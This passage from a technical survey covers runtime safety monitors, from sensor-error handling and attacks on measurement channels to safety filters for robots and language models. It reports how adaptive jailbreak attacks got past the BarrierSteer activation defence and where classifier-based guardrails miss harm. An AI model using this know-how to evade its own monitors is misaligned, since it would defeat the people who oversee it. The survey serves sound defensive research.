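Unlike ModelPlex, which tests whether the model fits the system, this monitor tests whether the certificate fits the model. Suppose engineers use 2 − |x| as the certificate in the running example. On the nominal model, the region of states reachable from x = 0.4 first extends past the failure limit at the fifth step. The check at the limit then passes, because full correction brings the vehicle from 2 back to 1.9. With the error bound included, the region extends past the limit at the third step, and the check fails because the worst case from x = 2 is 2.33 even with full correction. The monitor can also approve a bad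 certificate if the error bound is out of date, so it needs a residual test running beside it.

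## Monitoring when the state is only partly seen

The override threshold and the residual test in the running example both require the exact value of x. Real sensors have errors, and some quantities that matter for safety have no sensor.

### What measurement error costs

Suppose the readings are accurate to within 0.05. With exact measurement, the monitor had to override the learned controller at a deviation of 0.438. It now has to override at a reading of 0.388, because the vehicle may actually be at 0.438. A reading can also be too high, so the monitor may override at a true deviation of only 0.338. The check on proposed inputs becomes stricter too. At a reading of 0.6, the largest outward push it can accept falls from 0.09 to 0.025, because the vehicle may be at 0.65. The safe set still extends to 0.9, since applying full correction requires knowing only the sign of x, and the sensor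 can get the sign wrong only within 0.05 of the operating point.

Sensor error weakens the residual test more. At a reading of 0.4, three errors can add up. The vehicle may be at 0.45, which makes the prediction too low by 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.055. The model error at 0.45 can reach 0.12, and the next reading can be 0.05 too high. The allowed residual therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.225. In the previous section, a residual of 0.21 at x = 0.4 refuted the error bound, but with this sensor the same residual passes.

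A monitor can recover some of the lost sensitivity by keeping a set of possible states. Suppose the first reading is 0.4, the controller applies u = −0.1, and the second reading is 0.55. The first reading puts the vehicle's deviation between 0.35 and 0.45. If the error bound holds, the next deviation can be anywhere from 0.185 to 0.515. The second reading puts it between 0.50 and 0.60, so only deviations between 0.50 and 0.515 are consistent with both readings.

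The fallback now takes over with u = −0.3. From this narrow set, the next deviation can be at most 0.40, and the next reading at most 0.45. If a heavy load has raised the growth factor to 1.55, the third reading will be about 0.55 again, so the monitor detects the fault. A monitor that started over from the second reading would accept a third reading of up to 0.56 and miss the fault.

### Some possible state, or every possible state

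In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) extend ModelPlex, their method for deriving checks from a safety proof, to sensors whose error never exceeds a known limit. The controller must choose an input that is safe for every true state the reading allows, and the engineers prove in advance that it does. The monitor checks only whether some possible true state could have led to the next reading. If both conditions hold, the system stays inside the invariant from the safety proof.

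A monitor that compares only successive readings can miss a slow drift. In one example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which the model assumes to be constant. If each reading can be off by up to Δ, two readings of the same speed can differ by 2Δ, so the monitor has to accept differences of that size at every step. Mitsch and Platzer show that the undetected drift can reach 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps. With Δ = 0.1 and a true speed of 0.5, the drift can reach 2 after nine steps.

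Their remedy is to carry the range of possible values forward from one reading to the next. In the vehicle example, readings of 0.55 and 0.42 put a constant speed between 0.45 and 0.52, so every later reading must fall between 0.35 and 0.62. They prove that the monitor preserves the invariant if the range of possible values never widens and the controller is safe for every value in it.

In the simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error in a model of a water tank, the monitor passed 93 per cent of the steps that were free of violations, and 94 per cent of the steps it passed were free of violations.

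### Probabilities instead of sets

A set of possible states gives an unlikely state the same weight as a likely one. If engineers know how likely each change of state and each sensor error is, the monitor can keep a probability for every state, update it with each reading, and override when the risk of failure within a chosen number of steps is too high. The usual model is a hidden Markov model, which has a finite list of states, a probability for each move between states, and a probability for each reading in each state.

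Suppose an aircraft is approaching a clear runway, and a ground vehicle moves onto it in the next step with probability p. The aircraft's camera reports a vehicle 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. After one such report, the probability that the runway is occupied is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

With p = 0.08, this is 44 per cent. If the engineers know only that p is between 0.05 and 0.2, it is between 32 and 69 per cent. A monitor that aborts the landing above 50 per cent would let it continue if it used the single estimate of 44 per cent, but would abort if it used the worst case of 69 per cent.

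*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, February 2026) puts an interval around every transition probability. Its monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals gives for the readings so far. The paper compares this monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities and reports the average risk given the same readings. The ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular run, because the readings do not reveal the state. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the interval monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one.

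The intervals start out very wide and narrow as data arrive. Each new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the observed frequency. Suppose the interval for the probability of a move starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and carries the weight of 10 observations. If the system then makes that move on 9 of 90 visits to a state, the lower bound becomes (10 × 0.01 + 9)/100 = 0.091 and the upper bound becomes (10 × 0.99 + 9)/100 = 0.189. Data that contradict the old interval get more weight.

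Skurka and colleagues show that as the number of samples goes to infinity, the intervals converge to the true probabilities and the monitor converges to the ideal one. The theorem requires the learned model to have the same states as the real system, and it does not guarantee that the intervals contain the true values when data are finite. If the next 900 visits produce 90 more moves, the interval shrinks to between 0.099 and 0.109. The standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.01, as large as the whole interval, so the true value could easily lie outside it. After N visits, the interval's width has shrunk roughly as 1/N, but the sampling error has shrunk only as 1/√N. With finite data, the case that the monitor is cautious therefore depends on experiments.

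Their benchmarks include an aircraft landing with traffic on the runway, two robots avoiding each other, and a game of snakes and ladders. They compared the interval monitor with an ordinary hidden Markov model learned from the same amount of data, and with two monitors that predict risk from the readings without a model, one using regression and the other a neural network with conformal prediction.

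On all but one of the small and medium benchmarks, the interval monitor missed at most as many dangerous situations as the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the state variables, so the convergence theorem did not apply. The interval monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The monitors without a model were much less accurate. However, Skurka and colleagues note that the conformal method was designed for systems with deterministic dynamics, so this comparison does not show how well it would work on those systems.

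The ordinary Markov model underestimated the risk on almost half the runs in one robot benchmark. Most of these errors were small, but the model made large ones on another benchmark with rarely visited states. On that benchmark, the interval monitor overestimated the risk because its intervals were still wide where it had little data.

To reduce the data needed, the method looks for series of readings whose lowest and highest possible risks are far apart, then collects more samples from the underlying states. On one benchmark, this achieved the same accuracy after exploring about two thirds as many states. The method requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state, and the learner must see the true states during training. The method also has trouble with large systems. It did not finish within 12 hours on a benchmark with 21,520 states, and on another with 10,760 states, every method's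 estimates were far from the ideal monitor's. On a medium benchmark, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, about eleven times as long as the ordinary Markov model.

### When a safe and an unsafe history look the same

Better estimation cannot help if a safe history and an unsafe one produce identical readings. Suppose the vehicle has two sensors, an attacker controls one of them, and they read 0.2 and 1.2. Either value could be true, and no calculation can determine which. A third sensor would identify the true value, because the two sensors the attacker doesn't control would agree.

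Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (October 2026) proves the general version for Simplex monitors. It considers a mobile network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, and some of the monitor's measurements come from handsets that an attacker may own. Suppose the sensors have no noise and the attacker can falsify any q measurement channels. A monitor that overrides the controller only when the state has really left its permitted region can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining channels still determine the state after any 2q are removed. If all the sensors measure x, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 of them.

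The number is 2q because an attacker who can falsify q channels only has to make the unsafe state indistinguishable from a safe one. Suppose the two states would produce different readings on only 2q channels. The attacker falsifies q of them to match the safe state. The other q still match the unsafe state, but the monitor cannot tell which set was falsified, because either explanation requires q falsified channels.

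The monitor needs only enough information to tell whether the system is safe, which can be easier to obtain than the full state. In a simulated ring of six cells, the full state could be recovered with at most one corrupted channel. The monitor could tolerate two corrupted channels if safety depended only on the load in one cell, and three if it depended only on the total load.

If trusted sensors, which an attacker cannot reach, are enough to determine the safety-relevant quantities, the monitor can tolerate corruption in every other channel. In the six-cell network, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted handset channel with two trusted counters inside the base stations, and all six with three. A monitor that reads only messages from the agents it oversees has no trusted channel. Al-Eryani tested one that scores how well the agents' reports agree. The scores stayed fairly high while the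 system left its safe set, because all the agents had reasoned correctly from falsified data.

Random sensor error is easier to handle than deliberate falsification because engineers can estimate how often it occurs. If each of three independent readings has a one in a hundred chance of being dangerously low, the chance that all three are is one in a million, and engineers can use that figure to bound the risk of failure. An attacker can falsify every channel they control at the moment it matters, so past error rates give no bound. Averaging more readings reduces random error but does not remove a constant offset that an attacker adds to every reading.

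A monitor can still protect the system by overriding whenever any state consistent with the readings is too close to danger. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that relied on one consistent estimate, chosen by the attacker, never intervened, and the load deviation reached 52.9 against a limit of 1. A monitor that checked every consistent state intervened at step 13 and kept the deviation below 0.6. The drawback is that this monitor also overrides unnecessarily, and the attacker can trigger these overrides at will. That may be acceptable for a network that can run on its fallback for a day, but less so for an aircraft that has to reach its destination.

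The observability condition is sensitive to model error. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated network, an error of about 0.14 per cent in the fitted dynamics raised the number of corrupted channels that appeared tolerable from one to three. The exact test counts a difference between two states as visible even if it changes the readings by only a billionth, and fitting errors create changes that small where none exist. A better test requires the change in the readings to exceed a minimum that depends on the sensor noise. With such a minimum, the fitted model gave the correct answer of one.

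Model error also hampers the attacker, who has to know how the hidden state affects each channel. With random errors of 1 per cent in the attacker's model, the falsification became detectable in 92 per cent of cases. The analysis covers a linear model and an attacker who always corrupts the same channels, and the numbers of corrupted channels that can be tolerated are specific to this small network.

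### Safety filters on learned latent states

A robot that works from camera images often has no list of state variables. For example, it would be hard to write down the state of an open bag of sweets, or an equation for when the sweets spill. Latent safety filters replace the true state with a latent state, a learned internal representation (the activations of a language model can play a similar role). An encoder turns each image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers, a dynamics model predicts how an action changes those numbers, and a classifier trained on labelled images recognises failures. The encoder and dynamics model together are called a world model.

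The filter then approximately solves the Hamilton–Jacobi game from the section on safe sets, using reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions. This version usually has no opponent that chooses the model error. The solution provides a fallback policy and an estimate of how close each action brings the robot to failure.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested such filters on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, with 60 trials for each method. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62 per cent of trials and succeeded in the other 38 per cent. A filter that switched to the fallback prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38 per cent because the robot never lifted the bag in the other trials. A filter that changed the proposed action as little as possible also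 prevented every spill, and the robot succeeded in 80 per cent of trials.

The smaller corrections required two changes in training. A failure classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed", so it gives the filter almost no information about which of two safe actions is safer. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalised abrupt changes in the output. They also trained the safety estimate on actions from the robot's ordinary policy, because an estimate trained only on the fallback's cautious actions was unreliable for those actions. They state that the method has no formal safety guarantee, because the representation, the dynamics and the safety estimate are all learned.

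The dynamics model can be badly wrong in situations absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car driving into an obstacle that no training run had entered. The model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place, so the filter rated the action as safe. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not detect this error, because the false prediction does look familiar.

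Their filter, UNISafe, instead measures how unfamiliar each combination of state and action is. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and counts strong disagreement between them as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to steer back towards familiar states. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

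| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it intervened about five times as often as the simpler filter, and one run in five still failed. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction on familiar runs, which limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar transitions. In a car simulation with no failures in the training data, the calibrated filter detected 95 per cent of unsafe states, but a modest increase in the threshold reduced this to 43 per cent.

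*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts to errors as they occur. At each step, the filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent differences, or residuals, to set the size of a range of possible prediction errors, and evaluates each action by the worst state within that range. This is a residual test in which larger residuals also make the filter more cautious. But if the encoder does not represent a variable, an error in that variable produces no residual until it affects something the encoder does represent.

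Training can encourage such omissions. An encoder that maps every image to the same numbers makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points to work showing that an encoder trained only to predict the next latent state can discard every unstable part of a system, which in the running example would be x. One remedy is to add safety labels to the world model's training, so that the latent state also has to predict failures.

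Labels cannot help much if the sensors don't pick up the relevant information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* A robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With infrared and colour cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 17.

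An ordinary accuracy score would have mostly hidden how little the colour images showed about safety. A classifier using only those images was right 87 per cent of the time, but mainly because most images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63 per cent. Kim and colleagues recommend estimating how much of the uncertainty about safety a sensor removes. In their estimates, the colour camera removed 22 per cent and infrared removed 80 per cent.

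They then trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour images, and ran the robot with only the colour camera. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it could not measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier on average and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera can detect a spill once it happens, but it cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set a stricter threshold, aiming to let through at most about 12 per cent of spills. In new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14 per cent of runs,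 both with the camera alone and with an added touch sensor. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the monitor allowed the movement in 60 per cent of runs with the touch sensor and only 18 per cent with the camera alone.

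## Monitoring language models and agents

A language model has no obvious state variable like a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, which determines how close the vehicle is to failure. The model has billions of weights, thousands of internal numbers for every word it processes, and a text that grows as it runs. An engineer has to decide which of these to treat as the state, and this choice affects which errors a monitor can make and which harms it can detect.

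### Four possible states

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a generative model as four nested dynamical systems, each advancing along its own axis. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the result determines the next token.

| Axis | One step | State | Input | Where the approximation lies |
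|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | moving to the next position in the text, within one layer | a summary of the earlier tokens | how quickly the summary forgets, and how the layer reads it | a summary of fixed size cannot exactly reproduce standard attention |
| Depth | passing through one layer | the activations of all tokens | a vector added to the activations | the sensor that reads a property, such as toxicity, from the activations |
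| Generation | adding one token | the text so far | a change to the rule that picks the next token | the forecast of how the text will continue |
| Interaction | one exchange with a user or a tool | the whole context, including replies and tool results | a prompt or other intervention | the response of the outside world |

The depth axis has no model error in the usual sense, because anyone with the weights can compute each layer exactly. The approximate part is the sensor, which engineers fit by regression. In its simplest form, the sensor's reading is w·h + b, where h is the activation. If the reading leaves a chosen band, the controller adds to h the shortest vector that brings the reading back. For example, if w has length 2, the reading is 0.9 and the upper limit is 0.5, the controller moves the activation by 0.4/2 = 0.2. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite tests in which such a controller made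 Llama-3-8B's text less negative without making it less natural, and slowed a simulated robot run by π0.5 without lowering its success rate.

Nobody has equations for the next step on the interaction axis, but engineers can sample conversations to estimate which outputs a series of prompts can produce. They divide the range of possible outputs into cells, run random conversations and record the cells they reach. With ten cells, 104 conversations are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, every cell that a random conversation reaches at least 5 per cent of the time. In one test, Gemma3-4B had to adjust the formality of its text over five turns of feedback. The outputs it could reach from at least 90 per cent of starting prompts covered barely half the range. Such a test can show that prompting gives too little control, but it is weaker evidence that a harmful output is out of reach,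 because attackers do not choose their prompts at random.

A step on a slower axis ends only after all the faster processes inside it have finished. Ten replies of 100 tokens from a 32-layer model involve 32,000 passes through a layer, but a monitor that checks only finished replies can act ten times. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore want control at the level of finished replies to be the last line of defence. However, the consequences of an action appear only on the interaction axis, so a monitor that reads activations has to infer them.

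### Forecasting where a text is heading

The exact state on the generation axis includes stored vectors for every earlier token, so it grows with the text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) replaces this state with a single vector z, the activation of the latest token at layer 20. It also assumes that the model always picks the most probable next token, and so treats each vector as determining the next. Both simplifications lose information, because the latest activation summarises the earlier text but may not determine what follows, and many deployed models choose tokens partly at random.

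To define failure, they use a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, which gives the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The margin ℓ is 0.5 − c, and the value V is the smallest margin from now until the end of the response. One version of the method learns V by reinforcement learning, working backwards from each token to the one before:

V(z_t) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z_t) + γ · min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) },

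where γ is close to 1. A simpler version trains the network to predict the margin of the finished response from each token. In both versions, the monitor raises an alarm when V is zero or less.

This resembles the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion, but without a controller that chooses the best input or an opponent that chooses the worst error. V therefore forecasts what the model will do if nobody intervenes. In the running example, the uncorrected nominal vehicle passes the failure limit within ten steps from any deviation above 0.77, yet the fallback can hold deviations up to 0.9 even against the worst error. Karnik and Bansal write that a harmful completion is inevitable once V reaches zero, but this is true only if the estimate of V is exact and nobody intervenes.

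The method intervenes when V falls to a chosen threshold. It tries random small changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest V. The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. On Llama2-7b, the reinforcement-learning version flagged 98 per cent of offensive responses and 25 per cent of inoffensive ones. The simpler version flagged 96 and 16 per cent respectively.

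Llama2-7b produced offensive responses for only 4 to 14 per cent of prompts, depending on the dataset. At those rates, between 61 and 86 per cent of the first version's alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a small correction, but it is much less acceptable if an alarm stops the response or calls a human reviewer. The alarms came early, on average 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful completion.

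Karnik and Bansal tested the steering on prompts that led to offensive responses without it. The reinforcement-learning version made 85 per cent of these responses inoffensive on Qwen2-1.5B and 54 per cent on Falcon-7B, with the other three models in between. The better of two earlier methods achieved 30 to 48 per cent, depending on the model. But steering also made the responses less relevant to their prompts. In one example, it replaced a disturbing question about a child with an inoffensive but nonsensical one about being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

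Karnik and Bansal used the tweet classifier to define failure, produce the training targets and score the results, so all these figures depend on it. If the classifier misses a coded insult, the monitor learns to miss it too, and the evaluation counts the response as safe. They acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm, and they leave misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

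### Keeping activations inside a learned region

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply the control barrier functions described earlier to activations. Their method, BarrierSteer, learns several functions of the layer-20 activation. All of them should be zero or positive in safe text, and at least one should be negative in unsafe text. To collect data, they gave each language model 320 harmful requests, using nine attack methods designed to get round its safety training. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for such attacks, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

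Each token's activation gets the label of the whole response. For Qwen2-1.5B, this produced 2.3 million safe examples and 0.4 million unsafe ones. The labels are crude because the harmless opening words of a harmful response are also labeled unsafe.

By default, BarrierSteer trains four functions, b₁ to b₄, each a five-layer network. The training penalty pushes all four to be zero or positive at safe activations, and at least one to be clearly negative at unsafe ones. The method then merges them into a single barrier,

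B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κb₁(h)) + e^(−κb₂(h)) + e^(−κb₃(h)) + e^(−κb₄(h)) ),

which is smooth and never exceeds the smallest of the four. With κ = 100, it differs from the smallest by at most 0.014. If B is zero or positive, the activation satisfies all four conditions.

None of this training concerns how activations move. In the running example, a valid barrier must describe a region where the controller can keep the system using corrections of at most 0.3. BarrierSteer can change an activation by any amount, so any smooth classifier can serve as a barrier wherever its slope is not zero. This makes it easy to keep activations inside the region, but does not help show that the region is the right one.

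The method intervenes when at least one of the four functions is negative. It treats the change from the previous activation, v = h_t − h_{t−1}, as a velocity, and looks for the closest velocity u that satisfies

∇B(h_t) · u + αB(h_t) ≥ 0.

It then replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u before the model chooses the next token. If v violates the condition, the solution is

u = v − (∇B · v + αB) ∇B / |∇B|²,

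with B and its slope evaluated at h_t. Suppose the activation is a single number and the learned region is h ≤ 0.9, so that B = 0.9 − h. If h moves from 0.8 to 1.0, then v is 0.2 and B is −0.1. With α = 0.01, the default, u can be at most −0.001, and the method replaces 1.0 with 0.799.

The formula avoids a search at every token. BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, while SaP, an earlier method that encloses safe activations within flat boundaries, took at least 140.

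Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition. They also prove that, if activations follow the assumed local dynamics, the violation for an activation outside the region is multiplied by at most e^(−α) at each step. With α = 0.01, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1 per cent per step. The actual correction can be much larger, as in the example, because it also cancels the outward movement.

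The assumption about local dynamics, which treats the change from one token to the next as a short, smooth movement, is harder to check. Tran and colleagues argue that it only has to hold for one step at a time, since the method checks the barrier again at every token. But an engineer who doubts the assumption cannot shorten the step, as they could for a vehicle, because a token is the smallest step.

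The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on requests that were not in the training data. The fixed attacks are the nine methods used in training. The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, optimises its prompt against the defended model.

| Model | Fixed attacks, no defence | Fixed attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
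| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The Gemma row shows how misleading a test with known attacks can be. The test made at least 720 attempts, using nine attack methods on 80 requests, and none succeeded. If future attacks resembled these, this result would suggest a success rate below about one in 240. But the adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against the same defence, and its success rate varied widely between training runs. BarrierSteer still did much better than SaP, which let through 63 to 76 per cent of adaptive attacks on the four models.

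The defence had little effect on general knowledge scores, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most four percentage points. Tran and colleagues conclude that it preserves the models' usefulness, but in their table Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 25 to 13 per cent. Reducing α to 0.001 did not undo this drop, and SaP and two simpler steering methods caused a similar one. Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on this model to 3 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless requests.

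Engineers can also train barriers for different dangers separately and combine them later. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud, privacy violations and violence. Without steering, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 22.8 per cent of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Linear barriers reduced it only to 2.9 per cent, so the curved boundaries helped. As in Karnik and Bansal's tests, however, the classifier that labelled the training data also judged the results.

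### Judging actions by their consequences

Inoffensive text can still cause harm, as when an order that contains no suspicious words empties a customer's bank account. Language model guardrails usually block the output, but this can also be dangerous if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore define failure by what happens in the world. Their margin ℓ(s) is a distance to failure that depends on the true state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The guardrail does not observe s. It receives a text description and forms a latent state z from recent observations and actions. The safety value is

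V(z) = max over policies of ( min over all future times of ℓ(s) ).

Unlike Karnik and Bansal's value, this one includes the best available recovery. It does not include an opponent that chooses the model error. Pandya and colleagues note that a worst-case version exists for latent states that could correspond to several true states, but for simplicity they assume each latent state corresponds to only one.

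For every action a, the guardrail estimates Q(z, a), the smallest future margin if the agent takes that action and the guardrail then acts as safely as it can. If Q is positive for the agent's proposed action, that action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest Q, much as a Simplex monitor switches to its fallback.

The guardrail, called ReGuard, is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Pandya and colleagues trained further in a simulator. A language model normally gives each possible next token a score that reflects how likely it is. Training turns these scores into values of Q by moving them towards

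(1 − γ)ℓ(s₊) + γ · min{ ℓ(s₊), max over a₊ of Q(z₊, a₊) },

where the plus signs mark the next step and γ is 0.99. The first term makes the calculation converge, but it can also hide distant failures. If the margin is 1 until a failure n steps away, where it becomes −0.5, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 × 0.99ⁿ. This is positive once n exceeds 40, so the guardrail would approve an action that leads to certain failure. The tests were much shorter than that, but an agent that works for hours could take thousands of steps.

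Training a language model only for safety can reduce its output to gibberish. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for diverging from the original, but this would shift the values of Q, so zero would no longer mark the boundary between safe and unsafe, as the guardrail requires. Pandya and colleagues instead restricted ReGuard to the original model's most likely tokens. Training for the driving test took 66 hours on one graphics card.

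### The driving test

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and a language model chooses at each step whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. For the results below, each policy controlled the car for the entire run. The true-state controller, trained with the same algorithm as ReGuard, received the car's exact position and heading instead of text. In some runs, the car neither reached the goal nor failed.

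| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| True-state controller | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the true-state controller and far better than much larger models. However, those models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no training for the task, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The comparison therefore shows that training on outcomes helps, but not how well the leading models of late 2026 would do with more reasoning. Both obstacles stayed in fixed positions, so the test also does not show whether ReGuard could handle a new track.

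As a monitor, ReGuard approved too many actions. It correctly approved 99 per cent of the actions it could recover from, but flagged only 56 per cent of those it could not. It let the other 44 per cent go ahead and then failed to recover. It classified situations as recoverable or unrecoverable almost exactly as the true-state controller did, but its own driving was not as good as the best possible. The running example has the same problem when a damaged actuator delivers half the correction and the monitor still uses the old limit of 0.9.

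### Why a one-step monitor acts too late

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to oversee other language models as they drove, and compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier for chatbots, that they trained on driving data. In that training, they labelled an action unsafe only if the next state was a failure. The LlamaGuard version stopped the simulation when it detected danger. This produced the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail, and a real car at speed cannot avoid a crash by ending a simulation.

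They then gave this monitor a good recovery policy, trained to copy the true-state controller's choices. That policy reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it was in control throughout. As a fallback for the one-step monitor, it barely improved on having no guardrail, because the monitor switched to it too late.

The numbers in the driving prompts show why. The car travels 5 metres per step and has a turning radius of 12 metres, and on the same scale each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres. A car heading straight for the centre of an obstacle must start turning at least 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge to avoid a collision. A one-step monitor detects no danger until the edge is within 5 metres, and by then even the sharpest turn ends in a collision. A monitor that accounts for recovery has to reject "straight ahead" at any distance below 13.4 metres, because another step would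 leave less than 8.4 metres.

In the running example, likewise, a monitor that overrides only if the next deviation could exceed 2 does not act until x is about 1.28. In the worst case, the vehicle then fails at the fifth step despite full correction. The monitor that accounts for recovery already overrides at x = 0.438. More data about immediate outcomes would not remove this difference, because an action that makes a later failure unavoidable would still be labeled "safe".

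### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, and the model ReGuard was trained from succeeded with 5. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these results reliably. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may already have learned good recovery strategies for tasks that are common on the web.

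In the last test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver reached the goal in 44.9 per cent of runs without advice and 64.2 per cent with ReGuard's advice, while failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. For a more stubborn driver, who did the opposite of what was advised unless the advice sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The experimenters put the correct steering choice into ReGuard's prompt, so these figures mainly measure how well it persuaded the driver.

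### What the guarantees cover

Only BarrierSteer has a theorem about its corrections, and the theorem applies to the region its classifier has learned. Suppose the monitor in the running example has only a classifier's estimate, y, of x. A controller can guarantee that y stays between −0.9 and 0.9, but the classifier, unlike the sensor in the previous section, has no known limit on its error. If the error can reach 0.5 in unfamiliar conditions, x may be 1.4 when y is 0.9, and no controller can rule out failure at x = 1.4.

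To extend a guarantee from activations to harm, an engineer would need a limit on how often the classifier can be wrong about whether the text is harmful. Neither BarrierSteer nor latent reachability provides one, and an adaptive attack searches for prompts where the classifier labels the activations safe but the text is harmful. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended property, and that it applies to activations, not to the worst text the model might produce.

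Perrier argues that a guarantee about a model's outputs has to cover both the random choice of tokens and the remaining error in the learned parameters. Karnik and Bansal avoid the randomness by assuming that the model always picks the most probable token. If a deployed model samples its tokens instead, it may follow a path that the monitor did not forecast.

A guardrail trained on outcomes doesn't have to infer harm from a text's wording, but it depends on the simulator that supplies those outcomes. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for ReGuard. They point out that existing guardrails have none either, and that conformal prediction could provide one after training. Such a guarantee would not extend to real roads or shops if the simulator were wrong about them, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks still lack a reliable simulator. ReGuard also learns a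 single definition of failure, so a user who defines harm differently would need a newly trained guardrail.

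## Monitoring a system that is still learning

A monitor's model and error bound describe the system as it was when engineers collected the data. Fisac and colleagues, for example, treat the model error as an unknown but fixed function of the state. Under that assumption, an old measurement is as good as a new one. If the system is still learning or its surroundings are changing, old measurements can become inaccurate.

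### How drift escapes a fixed monitor

Suppose the growth factor in the running example gradually rises from 1.1 to 1.35. The cause might be a heavier load, as in earlier sections, or wear, or further training if the monitored system is itself a network. Without any other disturbance, the residual test raises an alarm only when |x| exceeds 0.6. The monitor overrides the learned controller at |x| = 0.438, so in normal operation the state never gets far enough to trigger the alarm.

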